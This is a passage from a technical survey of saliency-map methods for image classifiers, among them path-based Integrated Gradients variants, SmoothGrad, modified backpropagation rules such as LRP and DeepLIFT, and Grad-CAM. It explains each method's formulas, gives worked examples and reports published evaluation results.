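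Integrated Gradients divides up the change between two pictures, and the flat stretch is part of that change, so a zero for pixel 1 is defensible on those terms. But most people who look at a saliency map want to know which pixels the prediction depends on, and for that purpose the zero is wrong. The test uses random surfaces rather than trained networks, so it shows that the error can occur but not how often. Later sections describe Kapishnikov and colleagues' remedy, which was to sum attributions over regions, and the limits that mathematicians have proved for complete methods in general.

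### Other paths

Speckle in the maps has a similar cause. In 2021, Kapishnikov and colleagues tracked the model's output and gradients along the straight path for one photograph. After about 30% of the path, the output hardly changed, but the gradients stayed large. Where this happens, irrelevant pixels can accumulate positive and negative attributions that cancel in the total but remain visible in the map.

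Their method, Guided Integrated Gradients, therefore chooses the path as it goes:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, pick the 10% with the smallest derivatives, ignoring signs.
3. Move only those pixels towards their values in the photograph, and add their contributions to the map.
4. Recompute the gradient and repeat until every pixel has arrived.

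The method changes pixels with large derivatives later, because their derivatives may have fallen by then. It is still complete, as it would be with any path. It can't process the steps in parallel, since each one depends on the last. The path can also pass through images unlike any in the training data. To limit this, Kapishnikov and colleagues include an option that forces the path to meet the straight line at evenly spaced anchor points.

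They first tested Guided Integrated Gradients on closed paths, which lead from a photograph through two random points and back. They define a feature's true attribution as its average over all possible paths, which is zero for a round trip because the attributions from each path and its reverse cancel. Over 10,000 round trips on ImageNet photographs, the mean squared error of Guided Integrated Gradients was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller than that of Integrated Gradients, depending on the network. However, the test favours methods that produce small values everywhere, and Guided Integrated Gradients is designed to keep contributions small.

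These methods look weaker when scored against human-drawn regions. All methods that needed a baseline used a black image here, and the ImageNet column is for an Inception network.

| Method | ImageNet | Open Images | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Gradient | 0.634 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
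| Guided Integrated Gradients, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients | 0.773 | 0.662 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 |

The edge detector measures only how much each pixel differs from its neighbours, without using the network. Integrated Gradients scored 0.045 higher than the edge detector on ImageNet but lower on Open Images, another large set of photographs. Guided Integrated Gradients did better on both, but without anchors it scored below the edge detector on the retina photographs. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 anchors as a default.

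They also used a score that needs no human outlines. To compute it, they sharpened a blurred picture region by region in the order given by the map and tracked the softmax output as detail returned, much as in the insertion test. On ImageNet with the Inception network, Integrated Gradients scored 0.499 and Guided Integrated Gradients with 40 anchors scored 0.551. Grad-CAM, a coarser method covered later that doesn't score single pixels, scored 0.739. The better path raised the score, but the gain was small compared with the remaining gap to Grad-CAM.

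Blur Integrated Gradients, the method of Xu and colleagues, replaces the fade-in with a gradual sharpening. If $L_\alpha$ is the photograph after a Gaussian blur of strength $\alpha$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial F(L_\alpha)}{\partial L_{\alpha,i}} \, \frac{\partial L_{\alpha,i}}{\partial \alpha} \, d\alpha$$

The argument for blurring comes from scale-space theory, the mathematics of viewing an image at many levels of detail. As a Gaussian blur grows stronger, local peaks in brightness can only sink and local dips can only rise, so blurring destroys features and never creates them. Under a few further conditions, the Gaussian is the only blur with this property. The most blurred image still serves as a baseline, since the user must decide how much blur leaves an image without information, although Xu and colleagues say that their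 method removes the need for one.

The path has the advantage of showing the level of detail at which the evidence appears. For a steel arch bridge, most of the attribution came while the picture was quite blurred. For a Maltese dog, it came when the picture was nearly sharp, which fits the fact that breeds differ in fine details.

In another example, the network correctly classified a container as "eggnog". Only the blur path marked the printed label, while Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients marked the top of the container. Xu and colleagues then found that the network classified similar containers with no printed label as "water jug". This finding supports the blur map with evidence from the network's behaviour rather than a viewer's expectations.

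In their larger comparisons, the methods' results were closer. They took 50 photographs from each of 100 classes and recorded the last wrong label the classifier gave before the right one, reasoning that a natural path should pass through related classes. On WordNet, a tree of word meanings, the average distance between the wrong and right labels was 8.59 for the blur path and 9.17 for a fade-in from noise, a difference that was only just statistically significant. On retina photographs, the blur method scored 0.831 for separating annotated lesions from the rest, against 0.828 for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. On the F1 score, which has the same form as the Dice coefficient, it did worse than all three versions of Integrated Gradients they tried (0.293, against 0.296 to 0.344).

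Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI; Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) changes what each step along a path contributes. It keeps the direction of the gradient that accounts for the change in output and drops the rest as noise. IDGI leaves the choice of path to other methods and can be added to any that approximates its integral by a sum of steps. Yang, Wang and Bilgic reported large improvements for three such methods on many measures.

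*Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) retested IDGI and mostly confirmed the gains for MobileNetV2 and the ResNet family, but not for every method that IDGI is meant to improve. It also found IDGI more sensitive to step size. Researchers continue to propose new paths, as in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad needs neither a baseline nor a path. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to the photograph, compute the gradient map of the noisy copy, repeat this many times and average the maps:

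$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M_c$ is the gradient of the logit for class $c$, and each $\varepsilon_j$ is a separate sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Judging by eye, they found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) still used 10% noise and 50 copies.

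Smilkov and colleagues motivated averaging by changing a photograph's pixel values in a random direction, by too little for a person to notice. The network's label stayed correct throughout, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed greatly. Similarly, the score $S = x + 0.01 \sin(100x)$ never differs from the straight line $S = x$ by more than 0.01, yet its slope varies between 0 and 2. Averaging the slope over noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives 1, the slope of the line. With 50 random copies, the typical error of this average is about 0.1.

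With enough copies, the result is the gradient of a different function, the average logit over all noisy versions of the photograph, provided the maps keep their signs until after the averaging. SmoothGrad therefore explains how the network treats these noisy versions as a group. The distinction hardly matters if the network gives them all the same label for the same reasons. But if the noise changes the predicted label from "gazelle" to something else for half of the copies, their gradients still enter the average, which then no longer describes the original prediction. Users can check for this with almost no extra computation by recording the predicted class of each copy, since the network has to process them all anyway.

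Adding noise also does not fix saturation. For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ raises the expected derivative from 0.034 to 0.056, still far below the function's total rise of 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. SmoothGrad averages gradients near the input, and the steep part of this curve is too far away. Integrated Gradients does reach the steep part, and users can combine the two methods by averaging the Integrated Gradients maps of noisy copies.

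Adding noise also pushes some pixel values outside the permitted range. For a pure black pixel, about half of the noisy values are below zero. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that gradients computed on these invalid images add noise of their own, and estimates that this noise accounts for up to 12.62% of almost every SmoothGrad map. It proposes adapting the sampling to avoid this.

Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye because they considered numerical evaluation an unsolved problem. Across 200 random images, SmoothGrad's maps looked more coherent than those from the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, most clearly for objects on a uniform background. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but they acknowledged that the speckle in a raw gradient map might accurately reflect a network's use of scattered pixels, in which case smoothing would hide that pattern.

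In later tests, the benefit of averaging over noisy copies depended on the task. In the comparison above, it raised the ImageNet score of Integrated Gradients from 0.655 to 0.773, a larger gain than the guided path gave. On retina photographs, it lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.637, about the same as the edge detector's score. Kapishnikov and colleagues suspect that this task calls for sparser maps. The signs of eye disease include tiny dark spots, and averaging that blurs out speckle may well blur out those too.

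### Training networks for smoother maps

None of these methods changes the network. Smilkov and colleagues also found that adding noise to the training images made the gradient maps cleaner, even without SmoothGrad. Combining training noise with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, take this approach further with adversarial training, the training on deliberately altered images described in the previous section. Their motive is a bound for a network with one layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth function. If the picture changes from $x$ to $x'$, the gradient changes by at most

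$$\sup_z |H''(z)| \; \lVert w \rVert^2 \; \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

Maps should therefore be more stable if the function curves less. The bound doesn't cover deep networks or ReLUs, whose slope jumps, so the support for the method comes from experiments.

Adversarial training alone had an unexpected side effect. Bhusal and colleagues tried to correct it by adding a smoothing block after the first block of layers. The smoothing block blurs each channel of the intermediate image with a Gaussian filter, mixes the channels with learned weights and adds the result to the unblurred version. They trained three versions of each network and compared their plain gradient maps on 1,000 test images that all three classified correctly.

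The Gini index measures sparsity and is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the attribution. Relative output stability compares the change in the attribution map with the change in the logits after a small alteration of the image, and lower values are better. FMNIST consists of small pictures of clothing, and ImageNette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
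|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST: accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| FMNIST: Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| FMNIST: output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette: Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
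| ImageNette: output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on FMNIST and CIFAR-10 but barely changed sparsity on ImageNette. It worsened output stability on all three datasets. Smoothing recovered about two thirds of that loss on FMNIST, four fifths on ImageNette and almost nothing on CIFAR-10, so ordinary training still had the best stability on each dataset. The main results for Integrated Gradients follow the same pattern, although a second table in the paper gives a better CIFAR-10 value for the smoothed network (4.16) than for ordinary training (4.25).

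Bhusal and colleagues also added noise to the images and compared the maps before and after. By this measure, adversarial training made the maps more stable, and smoothing made them more stable still. This need not conflict with the output stability result, because output stability is the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the logits. Adversarial training aims to make the network's outputs less responsive to small alterations. If it reduces the change in the logits more than the change in the maps, the ratio gets worse even though the maps are steadier.

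Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision then rated gradient maps for FMNIST and CIFAR-10 images on a five-point scale. They rated the ordinary networks 2.08, the adversarially trained ones 2.99 and the smoothed ones 3.33 on whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision. The ratings for whether the map made them trust the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. So the students trusted the smoothed networks, which were right about 80% of the time, more than the ordinary ones, which were right about 90% of the time. The images were a small sample, and the students saw no accuracy figures, but their ratings show how a cleaner map can raise confidence in a less accurate classifier.

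## Changing the rules of the backward pass

Some methods replace parts of the chain rule in the backward pass to get cleaner maps from a single image and an unaltered network. The best known are the deconvolutional network, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. Their maps can be much sharper than plain gradients, but some hardly change when the user picks a different class.

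### Four rules at one ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus developed the deconvolutional network (DeconvNet) to show which part of an image activates a chosen unit deep inside a classifier. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) describes how it works. The user sets every other unit in that layer to zero and runs the network in reverse, down to the image. Max-pooling has no exact inverse, so the forward pass has to record the position of each maximum. These positions are called switches.

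DeconvNet's reversed network is equivalent to an ordinary backward pass with a different rule at the ReLUs. An ordinary backward pass blocks the gradient at any ReLU whose forward input was negative. DeconvNet blocks the backward signal wherever that signal is negative, regardless of the forward input. Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues proposed, blocks the signal if either value is negative. A relevance rule propagates shares of the class score instead of derivatives, and these shares pass through the ReLU unchanged. A unit with zero output gets no share because it contributed nothing to the next layer.

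| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation | Relevance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | none arrives |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none arrives |

In the third row, DeconvNet sends a signal through a unit that was off, although a small change to that unit's input would not affect the output. In the second row, both DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation discard evidence that the unit lowers the score.

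Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule because their network had no max-pooling and therefore no switches. Without switches, DeconvNet produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers, while Guided Backpropagation gave sharp images. Guided Backpropagation also gave cleaner images than DeconvNet on a network trained with max-pooling. They judged these results by eye and point out that neither method computes a true gradient.

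### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It starts with the logit of the chosen class and divides it among the units of the layer below. It then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units below that one, and continues down to the pixels. The total should stay the same at every layer:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = S_c$$

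Under conservation, the pixels' shares add up to the logit itself, whereas under completeness they add up to its difference from a baseline. Neither property determines how the total is divided among the pixels. Sarpong and Commey class the conservation rule as a modelling choice that authors should report.

Let $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ be the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, the product of the lower unit's activation and the connecting weight. The epsilon rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

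$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\varepsilon + \sum_k z_{kj}} R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the shares when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 5 and −4.9 sum to 0.1, so with $\varepsilon = 0$ a relevance of 1 splits into 50 and −49. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it splits into 25 and −24.5, and half of the total is lost. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera et al., 2021) describes this loss as intentional, because $\varepsilon$ absorbs relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory.

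The alpha-beta rule handles positive contributions $z^+$ and negative contributions $z^-$ separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only positive contributions count. This version is also called the $z^+$ rule. Deep Taylor decomposition, a related method, uses it for layers that follow a ReLU.

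An invented network with two pixels, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, shows how much the choice of rule matters. It has two hidden ReLU units and one logit:

$$h_1 = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2 = 4, \qquad h_2 = 4x_1 - x_2 = 2, \qquad S = 2h_1 - h_2 = 6$$

| | Epsilon rule, $\varepsilon = 0$ | Alpha-beta rule, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Hidden unit 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Pixel 1 | 8 × 3/4 − 2 × 4/2 = 2 | 6 × 3/4 = 4.5 |
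| Pixel 2 | 8 × 1/4 − 2 × (−2/2) = 4 | 6 × 1/4 = 1.5 |
| Sum over pixels | 6 | 6 |

Both rules conserve the total, but they rank the pixels in opposite orders. Pixel 1 strengthens hidden unit 2, which lowers the logit, and the alpha-beta rule leaves out that effect. Neither result matches a removal test, which gives the pixels equal importance because setting either one to zero lowers the logit from 6 to 2.

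The epsilon rule's column is identical to gradient times input because both derivatives equal 2. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the two methods match for any ReLU network without bias terms, so the maps from this simplest form of LRP are just as noisy. The sharper maps come from rules that favour positive contributions.

### DeepLIFT and differences from a reference

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced in 2017, propagates differences from a reference. It first runs the baseline image through the network and stores every unit's activation. In the backward pass, its Rescale rule replaces the slope of each nonlinearity $g$ with a ratio of differences:

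$$m = \frac{g(z) - g(z^0)}{z - z^0}$$

Here $z$ is the unit's input for the photograph and $z^0$ its input for the baseline. The resulting attributions satisfy completeness.

This solves the earlier problem of the cat whose two ears saturate the score. The capped sum is $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$. For the baseline (0, 0), the ReLU's input and output are both 1. For the picture (1, 1), the ReLU's input is −1 and its output is 0. The ratio is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5, so each ear gets an attribution of 0.5, whereas the gradient gives both ears zero.

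With an all-zero baseline and no bias terms, every reference activation is zero. The ratio is then 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, and the result is again gradient times input. With biases or a different baseline, the two methods differ. Sarpong and Commey list a result that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule converges to Integrated Gradients in the limit of small input increments.

### How Guided Backpropagation copies the picture

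*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) gives one reason why sharp maps may reveal little about the class. It analyses a randomly weighted network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer. This network has learned nothing, so a faithful map should look like noise. The paper proves that, with enough filters, Guided Backpropagation instead approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class the user selects.

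Consider one small patch $y$ of the picture. The network has $N$ random filters $w_i$, each connected to the class logit by a random weight $V_i$. The forward ReLU keeps only the filters that respond positively to the patch, and the extra backward ReLU keeps only those with positive $V_i$. If all weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, the map at the patch is

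$$\sum_{i:\, w_i \cdot y > 0} \max(0, V_i)\, w_i \;\approx\; N \frac{c^2}{2\pi} \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

The filters that respond positively to a patch all lie in the same half of patch space as the patch. Their components perpendicular to the patch cancel, so their average points in the patch's direction. The class affects the result only through the weights $V_i$, and the average of their positive part is the same for every class. The plain gradient keeps the signs of $V_i$, which average to zero, leaving noise.

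Small filters make the image easier to recover, because fewer of them are needed to cover the space of possible patches. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, Guided Backpropagation produced a recognisable image of a cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave only noise. DeconvNet also gave noise in the convolutional network until they added max-pooling, which mostly selects active units and so has much the same effect as the forward ReLU.

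The theorem assumes random weights, so it does not cover a trained classifier. Nie and colleagues tested VGG-16, a 16-layer network, on 10,000 ImageNet images, comparing maps for two randomly chosen classes per image. Plain gradient maps differed far more between classes than Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet maps did. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same.

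The trained network affects Guided Backpropagation maps because its convolutional layers remove much of the background and keep edges and other patterns. Nie and colleagues therefore call the result partial image recovery. A sharp outline of a panda shows that the panda's edges passed through these layers, but it isn't evidence that they supported the label "panda" over any other.

### Why positive relevance loses the class

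The $z^+$ rule has a similar weakness for a different reason. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, write each layer's rule as a matrix that multiplies the relevance coming from above. Under the $z^+$ rule, no entry of these matrices is negative. They prove that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, under conditions that exclude cases such as orthogonal columns in the limit. A rank-one matrix has the form $C = c\,\gamma^T$, so for any starting vector $v$,

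$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^T v)$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the starting vector, which contains the choice of class, can change only the scale or sign of the map. Rescaling the map for display removes differences in scale.

In a network with two units per layer, each unit might pass 70% of its relevance straight down and 30% to its neighbour. If all relevance starts on the left for class A and on the right for class B, then after one layer the left unit has 70% of the relevance for A and 30% for B. These shares are 58% and 42% after two layers, and differ by about 0.01 percentage points after ten. If each unit instead passed 150% down and −50% to its neighbour, the total would still be conserved, but the difference between the classes would double at every layer.

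Sixt and colleagues tested this on a small six-layer network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 images. They started the backward pass from two random relevance vectors and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. In the six-layer network, the median similarity for the $z^+$ rule was above 0.999999. They also compared maps for the correct class and a random class by structural similarity, where 1 means identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

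Their results separate the relevance rules as follows:

| Rule | Loses the class? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$ | No | It keeps negative entries and behaves like gradient times input |
| $z^+$ rule ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) | Yes | All entries are non-negative |
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | Yes, in the tests | The negative entries were too weak to prevent convergence |
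| $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$ | Less on VGG-16, still considerably on ResNet-50 | Stronger negative entries slow convergence, but the maps are noisy |
| DeepLIFT | No | Positive and negative relevance can influence each other |

Sixt and colleagues tested their explanation of DeepLIFT's behavior by removing the exchange between positive and negative relevance. The altered version converged, as their theory predicted.

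A common compromise uses the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, this combination let the later layers change the brightness of whole areas of the map, but not the details inside them. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the maps still converged. Subtracting the map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class makes the remaining difference visible, but Sixt and colleagues found that this does not remove the convergence.

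They suggest that the problem went unnoticed for years partly because most test photographs show only one kind of object. If a photograph shows only a cat, a map that outlines the cat for every class still looks right.

### A disputed common explanation

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer one explanation for how Guided Backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule behave. Both methods remove negative terms during the backward pass, which brings the direction of the backward signal closer to that of each layer's activations and finally to that of the input. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps show which input information the network used and should not be read as importance scores.

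Zheng and colleagues tested this against the earlier theories on VGG-16. Nie and colleagues had assumed normally distributed weights, but Zheng and colleagues found that the input was recovered just as well with random weights spread evenly over all directions. When they set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero, the maps lost much of their content. They take this as evidence against the rank-one account, which they interpret as predicting that no change in the top layers can affect the map. However, removing nearly all the weights can produce the zero or orthogonal columns that the theorem excludes, which weakens this evidence.

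Their account also explains why these maps can score well on deletion tests, in which researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels. Those pixels feed many active units, so removing them disrupts the prediction, whatever class the map was meant to explain. A map can therefore score well even if it contains almost no information about the class.

### Relevance in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. Its attention layers update every token with a weighted average of values from all tokens, and they also compute the weights from the tokens. Relevance rules for ordinary layers assume fixed weights, so they don't apply directly to attention layers.

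Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give 2. Gradient times input assigns 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, so the attributions sum to 4 instead of 2. Halving both shares restores the total. Treating the weight as a constant and assigning everything to the value also restores it, but this hides how the network determined which patches to combine.

Layer normalisation causes the opposite error. It subtracts the average of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The numbers 3 and 1 become 1 and −1, and so do 6 and 2. Since scaling the input doesn't change the output, gradient times input sums to zero for each output, and all the relevance disappears. Holding the standard deviation fixed solves this. The two inputs 3 and 1 then contribute 1.5 and −0.5 to the output of 1.

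Researchers have added rules for these layers step by step. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, reports that a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, which carries relevance through attention layers and skip connections, outperforms maps made from attention weights alone. Those maps are a weak baseline, because attention weights show where a layer gathers information but not which class that information supports. Ali and colleagues extended LRP to transformers in 2022, but *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the blocks between them.

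AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) has special rules for attention and normalisation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the method to forecasting and writes it as input times a modified gradient, so one backward pass is enough. This form keeps negative values, and the rank-one theorem does not apply to it. That removes one known cause of class-blind maps but does not guarantee that the maps are faithful.

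Later work has extended the approach in several directions:

- *Revisiting LRP* (2025) also assigns relevance to positional encodings, the numbers that tell a transformer where each patch was.
- *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies relevance rules to the basic operations that automatic differentiation software records, so that users need not write new rules for each network design.
- *HiLRP* (2026) aims to keep conservation valid in vision transformers by building its rules around the basic operations of attention.
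- *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) aims to reduce the computation.

Conservation is still a weak test for all of them, as the two-pixel network showed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) addresses the same gap in transformers, where the relevance of one part of the input can differ from the effect of removing only that part.

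## Grad-CAM and maps taken from a deep layer

The methods in the previous sections carry a signal through every layer down to the pixels, and the signal can pick up noise or lose information specific to the class. Class activation methods stop at one of the last convolutional layers and enlarge the result to the size of the input image. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each position. Late feature maps are coarse, but they respond to whole object parts and preserve the rough layout of the image.

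### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, such a network averages each feature map over all positions, a step known as global average pooling, and feeds the averages to a single linear layer. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of positions, and $w^c_k$ the linear layer's weight for class $c$. Leaving out the constant term, the logit is

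$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}}_{\text{CAM at } (i,j)}$$

The second form has the same terms in a different order, so the class activation map divides the logit exactly among the grid positions.

Networks without this ending must be modified. Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of several networks with global average pooling and one linear layer, then trained them further. This usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. AlexNet, an older design, lost 8.5 points until they added two convolutional layers.

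### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the surgery by replacing the linear layer's weights with average gradients. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the picture through the network and store the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Run a backward pass from the logit $S_c$ to that layer, which gives one derivative for each position in each feature map.
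3. Average the derivatives over each feature map to get one weight per map.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results and set negative values to zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to image size by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells, and rescale it for display.

Steps 3 and 4 in symbols are

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

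Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those positions probably belong to other classes, and they found that keeping the negative values made localisation worse. Reversing the sign of the gradients gives a map of the regions whose removal should raise the network's confidence in the class.

In a network with the CAM ending, the derivative at every position of feature map $k$ is $w^c_k / Z$. Grad-CAM then equals CAM except that it sets negative values to zero and differs by a constant factor, which the rescaling removes.

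On ImageNet localisation with VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a top-1 error of 56.5%, against 57.2% for CAM on a retrained version of the network and 61.1% for the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues. CAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM on top-5 error, at 45.1% against 46.4%. These errors include wrong class labels, which the retrained network produced more often, so they don't measure the maps alone.

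### Grouping by a fixed grid

For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 by 14 positions, and that of ResNet-50 has 7 by 7. Each position stands for a square of the picture:

| Grid | Number of cells | Pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 14 by 14 | 196 | 16 × 16 = 256 |
| 7 by 7 | 49 | 32 × 32 = 1,024 |

Grad-CAM thus groups pixels, as superpixel methods do, but its cells have the same borders in every photograph. If the edge between a dog and the snow runs through a cell, the map cannot show it. Two birds 20 pixels apart may share a cell or lie in adjacent ones, and interpolation then merges them into a single patch. The maps look smooth largely because interpolation enlarges them, so their smoothness is a poor indication of how smoothly the evidence varies across the picture.

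Zhou and colleagues found that a finer grid helped localisation. GoogLeNet, with a 7-by-7 grid, had a top-5 localisation error of 49.3%, while a modified version with a 14-by-14 grid had an error of 43.0%, although it was worse at classification. They attribute the difference to the grid, but the modification also removed some layers and added another.

A bright cell may also reflect something well outside its own square. In VGG-16, each cell's square is 16 pixels wide, but a unit in the last convolutional layer receives input from a window of up to 196 by 196 pixels.

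Maps taken from a deep layer depend clearly on the class. The backward pass crosses only the few layers after the feature maps, so the gradients are less likely to shatter. In a network with the ending that CAM requires, it crosses only the pooling step and one linear layer. Selvaraju and colleagues tested class dependence on photographs with two kinds of object, asking 43 online workers which object a visualisation showed. The workers answered correctly in 44% of cases for Guided Backpropagation and in 61% for Guided Grad-CAM, the product of the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps.

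Guided Grad-CAM looks much sharper than Grad-CAM, but its fine detail, such as the stripes on a cat, comes from Guided Backpropagation and is weak evidence of what the network used.

To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs and compared the resulting changes in the network's score with each method's map. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM's correlation was the highest of the three, but still weak.

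The map also doesn't show how strong the evidence is, because the display stretches every map to the same range. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat so that VGG-16 assigned "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They count this as robustness, and the result makes sense for a method that explains the logit rather than the probability. But someone who saw only the boxer map couldn't tell that the network had assigned that label almost no probability.

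### Averaging can reverse the evidence

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, although later layers may use the same feature differently at different positions. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that this can put evidence in the wrong place. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

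$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij}$$

Suppose a network has one feature map with two positions and the score $S = 2a_1 - a_2$.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient | 2 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM, with average gradient 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| HiResCAM | 6 | −1 |

The score is 5, and setting the second activation to zero would raise it to 6. Grad-CAM still gives the second position a positive value. The HiResCAM values have the right signs and add up to the score.

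Averaging can also hide a position that raises the score. If the second gradient were −3, the average would be −0.5 and both Grad-CAM values would be negative. The final map would be blank, even though the first position contributes 6 to a score of 3.

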